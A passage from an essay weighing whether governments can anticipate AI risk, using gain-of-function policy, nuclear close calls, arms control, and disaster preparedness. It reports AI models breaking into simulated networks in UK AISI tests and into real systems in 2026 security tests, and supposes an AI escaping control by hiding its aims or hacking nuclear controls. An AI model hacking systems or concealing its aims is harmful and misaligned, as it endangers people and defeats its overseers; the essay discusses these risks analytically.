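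Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the independent board are in place. The suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd concern here. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too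 restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

The same order led to new rules on synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to build a dangerous virus. From October 2027, scientists with federal grants will have to buy it from certified suppliers that check every order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the design but notes that the policy was 15 months late and doesn't bind privately funded laboratories. The gain-of-function ban doesn't bind them either, and its drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

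### Other countries and the WHO agreement

In a July 2026 joint statement, the US health department (HHS) encouraged international partners to join the United States in ending dangerous gain-of-function research. This falls far short of a negotiated ban, and US policy deals with rival countries mostly by cutting off funding for research there.

Other governments do regulate their laboratories. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, compared the published guidance of ten G20 members with ten main elements of American practice. Nine of the ten had guidance comparable to at least one element, and Australia, Canada and China matched most of the extra American precautions for high-risk work. But the auditors looked only at documents and didn't check whether anyone enforced them, and the experience with the Global Health Security Index is a reason for some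 caution about good results on paper.

The main international response to COVID-19 is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025. It doesn't ban gain-of-function research. It also isn't in force, because countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of those vaccines in return for the samples they provide. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations saw no reason to rush. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members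 now hope to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the pandemic began. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is not taking part.

### What is left of Soares's argument

The United States has stopped funding the research that Soares wanted to ban, so "approximately nothing" no longer describes the response, and it was wrong to treat the failure of 2022 as final. The change came about six and a half years after the pandemic began, which is roughly how long his critics said reform takes.

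But his standard was international coordination, and governments still don't meet it. One country has restricted its own spending through an executive policy that a later president can undo. It is also doubtful that the policy came from officials finally listening to good advice. The administration that issued it had embraced the theory of a laboratory leak in Wuhan, and some of the experts who had asked for tighter rules worry about the ones they got. The government suspended work on tuberculosis but left private laboratories alone, which shows that it can act forcefully but not that it can choose the right targets.

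The gap for private laboratories matters most for AI. The US government could restrict gain-of-function research without a new law because it was paying for so much of it. Private investors pay for most of the development of advanced AI, so withholding grants would barely slow it. Restraining it would require legislation or an agreement between rivals. Governments have so far produced neither a law covering private gain-of-function research nor an international ban on it, even though far less money is at stake there.

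## What the nuclear record shows

Governments have done better at limiting nuclear weapons than at limiting dangerous virus research. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Optimists take this record as evidence that institutions can manage an extremely dangerous technology. Pessimists answer that the world came close to nuclear war several times and avoided it through luck.

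### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants. In return, the established nuclear powers promise to share civilian technology and work toward disarmament. Almost every country has joined. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes, South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan handed over the Soviet warheads left on their territory. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

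The largest arsenals have also shrunk. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 in January 2026, about 86% of them American or Russian.

Institutions don't deserve all the credit for this. Kennedy's fear was a guess, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. A bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are slow and expensive to make, in plants that are hard to hide. Inspections mostly stop new countries from getting weapons and do little to control those that already have them. By SIPRI's figures, the world has about 1,800 tonnes of these materials, and less than a tenth of that is under international safeguards or monitoring.

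### Close calls in 1962 and 1983

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and invade. None of them knew that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

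Meanwhile, American ships were hunting four Soviet submarines in the Atlantic, unaware that each carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on one of them, B-59, describes the chase in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The temperature aboard reached 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting in the bad air. The Americans dropped small charges to signal the submarine to surface, but to the crew the explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, shouting "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then calmed down, consulted two other officers and surfaced.

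The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, places the worst moment later, after B-59 had surfaced on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shining powerful searchlights and firing their cannons past the submarine. Savitsky thought the war had started and ordered an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo prepared. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

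In a popular version, which appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), three officers vote on whether to fire and Arkhipov vetoes it. Neither Orlov's recollection nor the Archive's account includes a vote. Orlov wasn't on the tower, and Arkhipov didn't mention his role in his only known public statement about that night. Savitsky probably gave the order, but nobody can say how likely he was to go through with it.

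The other famous case is a false alarm. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet bunker that checked satellite warnings of American missile launches. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and judged the alarm false. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite, the sun and an American missile field in Montana had lined up, so high clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

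Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but a bad one would probably not have been enough to start a war. Calling him the man who saved the world, as people often do, therefore probably goes too far. He had no authority to launch anything, and officers at any of at least three higher levels of command might have recognized the mistake. The Soviet Union had also built its forces to retaliate after enemy warheads exploded on its territory, rather than in response to a satellite warning.

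### Procedure, judgment or luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied American nuclear accidents to test two theories, which Borrie compares in *A Limit to Safety* (2014). According to high reliability theory, good design, training and backups can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part affects the next before anyone has time to step in.

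Sagan found many alarming incidents involving nuclear weapons, even though the military knew what was at stake and had plenty of money, conditions that should have favored the optimists' view. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the wrong alarm ring, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove out flashing his headlights to stop them.

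Hours later, the Air Force launched a long-range missile from Vandenberg in California because a test was already scheduled. Other missiles at the base had just been fitted with nuclear warheads, and nobody seems to have considered how a launch might look to the Soviet Union.

Backups can create new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base was under attack. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

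Procedure did prevent some of these incidents from getting worse. When a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of a massive Soviet attack in June 1980, American staff checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles. The officer on the runway, Arkhipov and Petrov all showed good judgment. But Arkhipov could just as easily have been on one of the other three submarines, and nobody had planned for a blocked stairway. Military organizations deserve some credit for training people who stay calm, but they can't count on such a person being present at every incident.

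The superpowers have a mixed record of learning from mistakes. The submarine commanders left what had happened on B-59 out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962, and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Borrie recounts that the US Air Force resisted adding safety devices to its warheads in the 1970s because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The Soviet Union did better after 1983. It apparently began using another satellite to watch the missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight couldn't cause false readings from both at once. But Petrov believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat.

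Sagan concluded that people who think nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever have to prove it, rather than rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed". That demand is reasonable, but each of these incidents needed several more things to go wrong before it could become a war, and we can't estimate how likely those were from a list of incidents. Borrie reproduces a Chatham House list of 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. The list includes Petrov's alarm, which was probably less close to war than B-59 was.

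### How little survival proves

If the chance of a nuclear war is *r* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for the 81 years since 1945. It also shows how someone who initially thought the three values of *r* equally likely should update after 81 years without nuclear war.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Belief before | Belief after |
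|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 64% |
| 1% | 44% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 8% | 33% | 6% |

Surviving this long without a nuclear war makes a 3% annual risk much less likely, but it barely changes the probability that the annual risk is 1%. This person should still put the chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years at 27%. The absence of nuclear war so far also doesn't show that anybody was competent, since a world with a 1% annual risk would get this far almost half the time.

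The risk also varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. If it was one in three that year and 0.1% in every other year, the chance of surviving all 81 years would be 62%, about the same as with a steady risk of 0.6% a year. Most of the danger would have come from a single crisis, and we could learn little from decades of calm about how leaders would handle another.

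Another problem is that only survivors can look back. If any nuclear war would have killed everybody, everyone alive in 2026 would see a record of survival, whether the yearly risk had been 0.1% or 3%. Some philosophers conclude that the record would then be no evidence about the risk. Others disagree, because we could easily not have been here, and our being here still needs explaining.

The problem is smaller if a nuclear war would have left many survivors, as most plausible ones would. Imagine many copies of history, and suppose that a nuclear war halves the number of people alive in 2026. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, about 96% of the people alive in 2026 across these histories would have had no nuclear war in their past. With a risk of 3%, 16% would. Seeing no war would therefore still favour the lower risk by six to one, compared with eleven to one if we ignored war's effect on the population.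 Close calls are useful partly because they don't reduce the number of people alive to study them.

### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a replacement. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026: *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

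China has little reason to agree to limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms reduction talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

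The world's total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025. Israeli and US attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 led to the end of continuous IAEA monitoring there. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty finished their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document.

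The United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals by more than four-fifths and then let the last treaty limiting them lapse. A fixed level of national competence can't explain this reversal. Both countries still have people who know how to negotiate limits and count missiles, but relations between the two governments have collapsed. An agreement to restrain AI would also have to survive changes of government and bad relations, possibly for decades.

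### A ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke

Daniel Kokotajlo tentatively suggested the ban on biological weapons as a case of governments acting sensibly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making or stockpiling these weapons, and 190 countries have joined. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for administering it, broke it on an enormous scale.

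Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The West learned how large the weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

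Soviet leaders had publicly agreed that nobody should have biological weapons, but cheating was easy because the same equipment can make vaccines. Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were cheating. Without inspections, a government that kept its promise had no good way to prove it. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, and SIPRI describes the treaty's 2025 meetings as deadlocked over procedure.

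The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, has worked better. By 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons several times after joining in 2013. Inspections therefore don't stop all cheating, but they make it harder to hide.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
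|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Nine armed states, and others that could build weapons | Any country with a modern biology industry | A few leading companies and their governments, then more as the technology spreads |
| What inspectors could look for | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Very little, since vaccine makers use the same equipment | Specialized chips and large data centres, but software is easy to copy |
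| Commercial value | Almost none for the weapons | Almost none for the weapons | Enormous |
| Agreement about the danger | Nearly universal | Nearly universal | Experts and governments disagree |

AI compares well with nuclear weapons in having few developers, at least for now, and data centres are easier to find than a secret laboratory. Commercial value is a bigger obstacle to restricting AI, because a government that stops companies from building more capable AI gives up products that people want to buy, while one that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its power stations.

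Avoiding nuclear war also took a different kind of restraint from the one AI may require. Leaders had to avoid using weapons they already owned, and they knew the other side could retaliate. If nobody can control an AI system, the danger begins when somebody builds or runs it, and a threat of retaliation can't deter the system itself.

Decisions about whether to build a weapon are a better comparison, and the record there is worse. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but it could not agree on terms with the Soviet Union. In 1949 a committee of leading American scientists advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead in January 1950, and within six years both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb. Each had reason to fear that the other would build the bomb even if its rival did not,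 as in Carlsmith's model of a race to superintelligence.

Sinick was encouraged that countries had used only two nuclear weapons in war, but MIRI also published his tentative conclusion that the Cuban missile crisis is evidence against elites handling AI well. He thought leaders had taken an enormous risk even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1%, and despite strong personal reasons to avoid it. He called this a guess based on a shallow investigation. The two views are consistent if leaders are bad at avoiding crises but fairly good at resolving them.

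Yudkowsky and Soares, who are much more pessimistic about AI, take hope from the same history in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). After the Second World War, many well-informed people expected a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it didn't happen because people understood the danger and worked to prevent it, and because leaders knew they would suffer too. They think governments could stop the race to superintelligence for the same reasons.

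Their argument fits the missile crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to avoid a war neither expected to win. It also explains why Soares can be hopeful about AI after despairing of pandemic policy, since few officials thought gain-of-function research might kill them personally. But Kennedy and Khrushchev knew from Hiroshima and hundreds of tests what nuclear weapons could do. Leaders deciding about superintelligence would have to act on a danger nobody has seen, while some of their own experts told them it wasn't real.

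## Reacting to danger and preparing for it

Anticipatory competence is the ability to act well on a danger before it has done visible harm, and reactive competence is the ability to respond well once it has. An institution can have either without the other.

The US Federal Reserve did little about reckless mortgage lending before 2008. Once banks began to fail, it lent on a vast scale, and most economists think this prevented a much deeper slump. Japan, by contrast, was better at preparing for the 1995 Kobe earthquake than at reacting to it. Its building rules were designed for big earthquakes, and most buildings that met the latest code stayed standing. But more than four hours passed before the prefecture formally asked for troops, and the government at first turned down foreign offers of help.

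### The reaction that pessimists didn't expect

Krakovna's lessons from the pandemic were mostly about failures to prepare. Sammy Martin accepted most of them in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), but noticed that many people who had worried early, Martin included, had expected the pandemic to be even worse. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. The economist Robin Hanson warned on 19 March against expecting much from governments that copied only "a few surface features" of China's policy. Two months later, countries from New Zealand to Germany had copied some of that policy and suppressed the virus, at least for a time. The British public also complied with lockdown more than expected. Scientists advising the government had been nearly certain that people wouldn't obey a strict lockdown, which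 was one reason it came late.

Part of the error was about the virus itself. Early data suggested that 10 to 20% of infected people would need a hospital, but the real figure was probably nearer 2 to 4%. This can't explain why people were also wrong about how many would catch the virus, or about what governments would do. Martin thinks those who got this wrong underestimated how forcefully people act at the last minute. The post calls this the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel, "We who are about to die don't want to". People and governments are strongly averse to danger when it is close, but this aversion fades as the danger recedes.

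The fading produced an odd pattern in R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Without precautions, R was between 3 and 4. In the United States it stayed close to 1 for months, which would be a strange coincidence if precautions cut it by a fixed amount. Martin thinks feedback kept R near 1, an idea Scott Alexander had also suggested. When cases rose, people stayed at home and officials tightened the rules, and when cases fell, both relaxed. Planning could lower R further. European lockdowns brought it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's brought it to 0.4.

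Martin doesn't claim that the effect produces advance planning, and whether it is enough depends partly on luck. The same late response would have worked perfectly if R had started at 1.5 or 2, and would have been hopeless if R had started at 8. Martin also suspects that people might react less strongly to AI than to disease, for which we have evolved feelings such as disgust. In Martin's scenario for AI, most people ignore a couple of years of warnings, then suddenly panic and ban development, either just before the crisis or just too late.

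One reader thought the effect might not carry over to other dangers, because people who stayed at home were protecting themselves. A cautious AI company gets no such protection, so fear alone may not produce restraint.

Most people did eventually catch the virus, as Dai had expected, but by then many had been vaccinated. Holding R near 1 was so valuable because scientists were using the time to develop vaccines. A late ban on AI would likewise need somebody to make progress on alignment while it lasted. Another reader doubted that such a ban would last more than several years, because developers would already be so close to superintelligence when it began that better algorithms could get them there.

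### Votes for relief but not for preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used American elections to investigate why people don't prepare more for danger when they dislike it so much. They combined the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,100 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They estimated whether the president's party gained votes in a county when spending there rose, after allowing for the county's usual vote and the national swing.

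Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, and an extra vote cost about $27,000 on average. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and about one cent before the 2004 election, if we leave out grants to fire departments that were mostly about terrorism.

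Yet preparedness seems to have been a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The margin of error for the first cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13, but even $1.60 would be a good return. They also note that if the government already funds the most urgent projects, the next dollar will prevent less.

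Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but some of their own results suggest that voters may have been rewarding payments to themselves rather than relief as such. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it served public purposes, such as clearing debris.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up survey in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). Most respondents wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes, and they preferred prevention to relief by 69% to 20%, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Some brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it. Ballot measures on prevention were as likely to pass as other measures, which shows that voters don't object to paying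 for prevention, but not that they prefer it to relief.

Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention spending, whereas relief follows disasters they have seen on the news. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If voters seldom hear about prevention, both studies could be right, because people would approve of it when a pollster describes it, but a politician who pays for a flood wall would still get little credit. That would be the kind of bad incentive Yudkowsky describes. Publicity could help if voters are uninformed, but it would do little if they don't care about the future.

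Good publicity is harder to get when prevention works. Sandberg observes in *Pandemic ethics*, written early in the pandemic, that the danger then looks minor and the effort overblown. Most floods and epidemics are also far smaller than the worst case, so anyone who prepares for the worst will usually seem to have overdone it.

### Ozone, computer dates and asteroids

Governments sometimes act before the damage occurs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer years later. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.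 They soon strengthened it to a near-total ban, and every country in the United Nations has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

The hole was alarming, but nobody had yet traced any cancers to it, and scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were the cause. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a case of anticipation, though several things made it easier. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and only a few companies made most of the CFCs. DuPont, the largest, endorsed international limits in 1986. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Governments could also begin with a modest cut and deepen it as the evidence improved.

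The Year 2000 problem arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Sandberg thinks the problem was serious and that diligent work solved it. He lists some faults that slipped through:

- spy satellites stopped working;
- systems at Japanese nuclear plants glitched;
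- more than 150 pregnant women got incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome.

Many people now remember the Y2K bug as hype. Their one good argument is that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less to prepare and suffered little more. But Russia relied less on computers, and both countries benefited from repairs that foreign software companies had already made. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody knows how much.

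Everybody knew the date on which the programs would fail, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke. Each company would also suffer from its own failures, so it had a selfish reason to pay for repairs.

Governments have acted on the danger from asteroids, which have killed hardly anyone in recorded history. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. Four years later, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within a decade, and it succeeded only a couple of years late. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The search cost only a few million dollars a year at first, astronomers can predict most orbits decades ahead, and no industry profits from asteroids hitting the Earth. Even with these advantages, NASA missed a later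 target. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, and by then astronomers had found only about 40%.

These cases show that institutions can anticipate dangers, but most of what helped them is missing for advanced AI. Nobody knows when someone will build a system that people can't control. Developers test their models, but no test is as simple as setting a clock forward. Companies also expect enormous profits from more capable AI and have no harmless substitute to sell instead. AI most resembles the CFC case in that a few companies do most of the work on the most capable systems.

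### When it is enough to react

Reacting is often the better policy, because preparing for every conceivable danger would use far more resources than it saved. Reacting is enough when people can see the harm, quickly learn whether their response is working, and survive the initial damage, and when the response takes effect faster than the danger grows.

The last condition depends on arithmetic. If harm doubles every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies the harm by 2^(*t*/*d*). Early in the pandemic, cases in many places doubled about every three days. At that rate, a two-week delay multiplies the number of cases by 2^(14/3), or about 25.

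Suppose a society can withstand harm a thousand times greater than the level at which people first notice it. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the society has about 30 days to respond if the harm doubles every three days, and about ten years if it doubles every year. If better monitoring let people notice the harm when it was half as large, the society would gain only one more doubling, which is three days in the first case.

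| Danger | Do people see harm early? | Is feedback quick? | Is the first blow survivable? | Can a response outpace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Yes | Yes, within weeks | Yes | Only with drastic measures |
| Ozone loss | No, cancers take years to appear | No | Yes | No, CFCs stay in the air for decades |
| Year 2000 faults | Mostly not before the date | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, if many systems fail at once |
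| A large asteroid | No, not until it hits | No | Perhaps not | No, unless people find it years ahead |
| AI that escapes human control | Perhaps not, if it hides its aims | Unknown | Perhaps not | Unknown |

If the first AI system to escape control could kill everybody, alignment, governance and restraint would all have to succeed beforehand. Anticipatory competence would then be a separate common factor, narrower than general competence. Successful reactions, such as the COVID-19 vaccines, would be weak evidence of how well society would handle AI, and low spending on disaster preparedness would be more relevant. But if early failures of control are small and visible, as Paul Christiano expected, reactive competence might be enough.

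### Less than eight months between two networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten, according to The Decoder.

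AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

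GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to assume that the public version could do the same to a real company. But the easier network had no active defenders either, so their absence can't explain the improvement since April.

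Two tests are too few to estimate a doubling time, and hacking is only one ability. Still, the two results came less than eight months apart, and US officials took more than 14 months just to write their policy on gain-of-function research. An institution that starts work only after a worrying result may find that the result is badly out of date by the time it finishes.

Some defenders did act early. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, and that by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in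 AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses in organizations that had neglected basic security. A fix issued before an attack protects only the customers who install it.

### Would a warning shot change anything?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger of the same kind. Many people hope for one with AI, because institutions that are bad at anticipating danger could then react to it.

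Soares doubts that governments would react well, given how they behaved after the pandemic. His colleague Rob Bensinger thinks a disaster could either delay AGI or bring it closer. Bensinger is more confident that it wouldn't take our civilization from "massively failing" at alignment to handling it reasonably well. He thinks a disaster could make the difference only if we were already close to success.

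Bensinger was replying to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum post that calls the pandemic the wrong comparison because most people regarded COVID-19 as a natural disaster, whereas there would be a company to blame for an AI disaster. The 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania has not been conclusively linked to any deaths, but the post says that the regulations that followed made new American reactors hopelessly uneconomic. It predicts that the response to an AI catastrophe will resemble the one after 11 September 2001, with a war in the wrong country but also new agencies and much larger security budgets.

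This is a good reason to expect a strong reaction, but Three Mile Island is a weaker example than it looks. American utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before the accident because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. France kept building reactors afterwards. One reader noted that the regulations hardly affected military uses. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on ordinary people buying powerful chips while the leading developers carried on.

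A strong reaction could also be harmful. Another reader feared that Congress would accidentally outlaw some of the most promising safety approaches, and that researchers would come to treat alignment as paperwork. People might not even agree that AI had caused a disaster. If a nuclear warhead went off in a city, for instance, some experts might suspect that an AI system had hacked the controls, while others blamed terrorists or an accident.

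A mild warning can make people less careful. Sandberg cites research finding that people who had come through a hurricane unharmed tended to think the next would be less likely and less damaging. Some had been only at the edge of the storm but believed they had felt its full force. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four American companies got into real computer systems, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. More capable models might do far more damage, but people could conclude from these incidents that AI accidents are manageable.

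Most of this argument is about governments, but one reply to Soares pointed out that a warning shot could matter more for the people who build AI. It could persuade researchers that the risk is real, lead more of them to work on alignment, and help safety advocates get companies to adopt particular techniques. This hope is more modest and probably more realistic, because a few companies can change course faster than a legislature. But competition would still give those companies a reason to explain the event away.

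Timing matters for researchers too, since alignment work may take years. The most useful warning shot Bensinger could imagine was an accident with a narrow AI system 20 to 40 years before AGI, but he didn't expect one. He had more hope for something like an excellent podcast that got AI researchers talking seriously about catastrophe. He thought it foolish for any of them to wait for a disaster before working on the problem.

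An event short of a disaster can also serve as a warning. The American policy debate shifted after Mythos, months before the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI.

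## How governments have responded to AI since 2023

By the end of 2021, several companies openly said they meant to build AGI, and governments treated them much like other technology firms. Gooen (2021), in *Why don't governments seem to mind*, found this odd, because a company that said it was building a private nuclear arsenal would get attention at once. Gooen assumed that officials took the talk of AGI for marketing, but thought their indifference could end quickly, especially in the United States.

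Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, replied that transformative AI was several decades away and that governments plan badly over such periods. He said they would pay more attention as it got closer, as they had with nuclear and biological weapons. David Manheim thought it was a mistake to treat the government as one person with one opinion. He said that the Defense Department isn't allowed to meddle in domestic business, that the FBI can only enforce existing laws, and that Congress, which could change those laws, was "really fundamentally broken".

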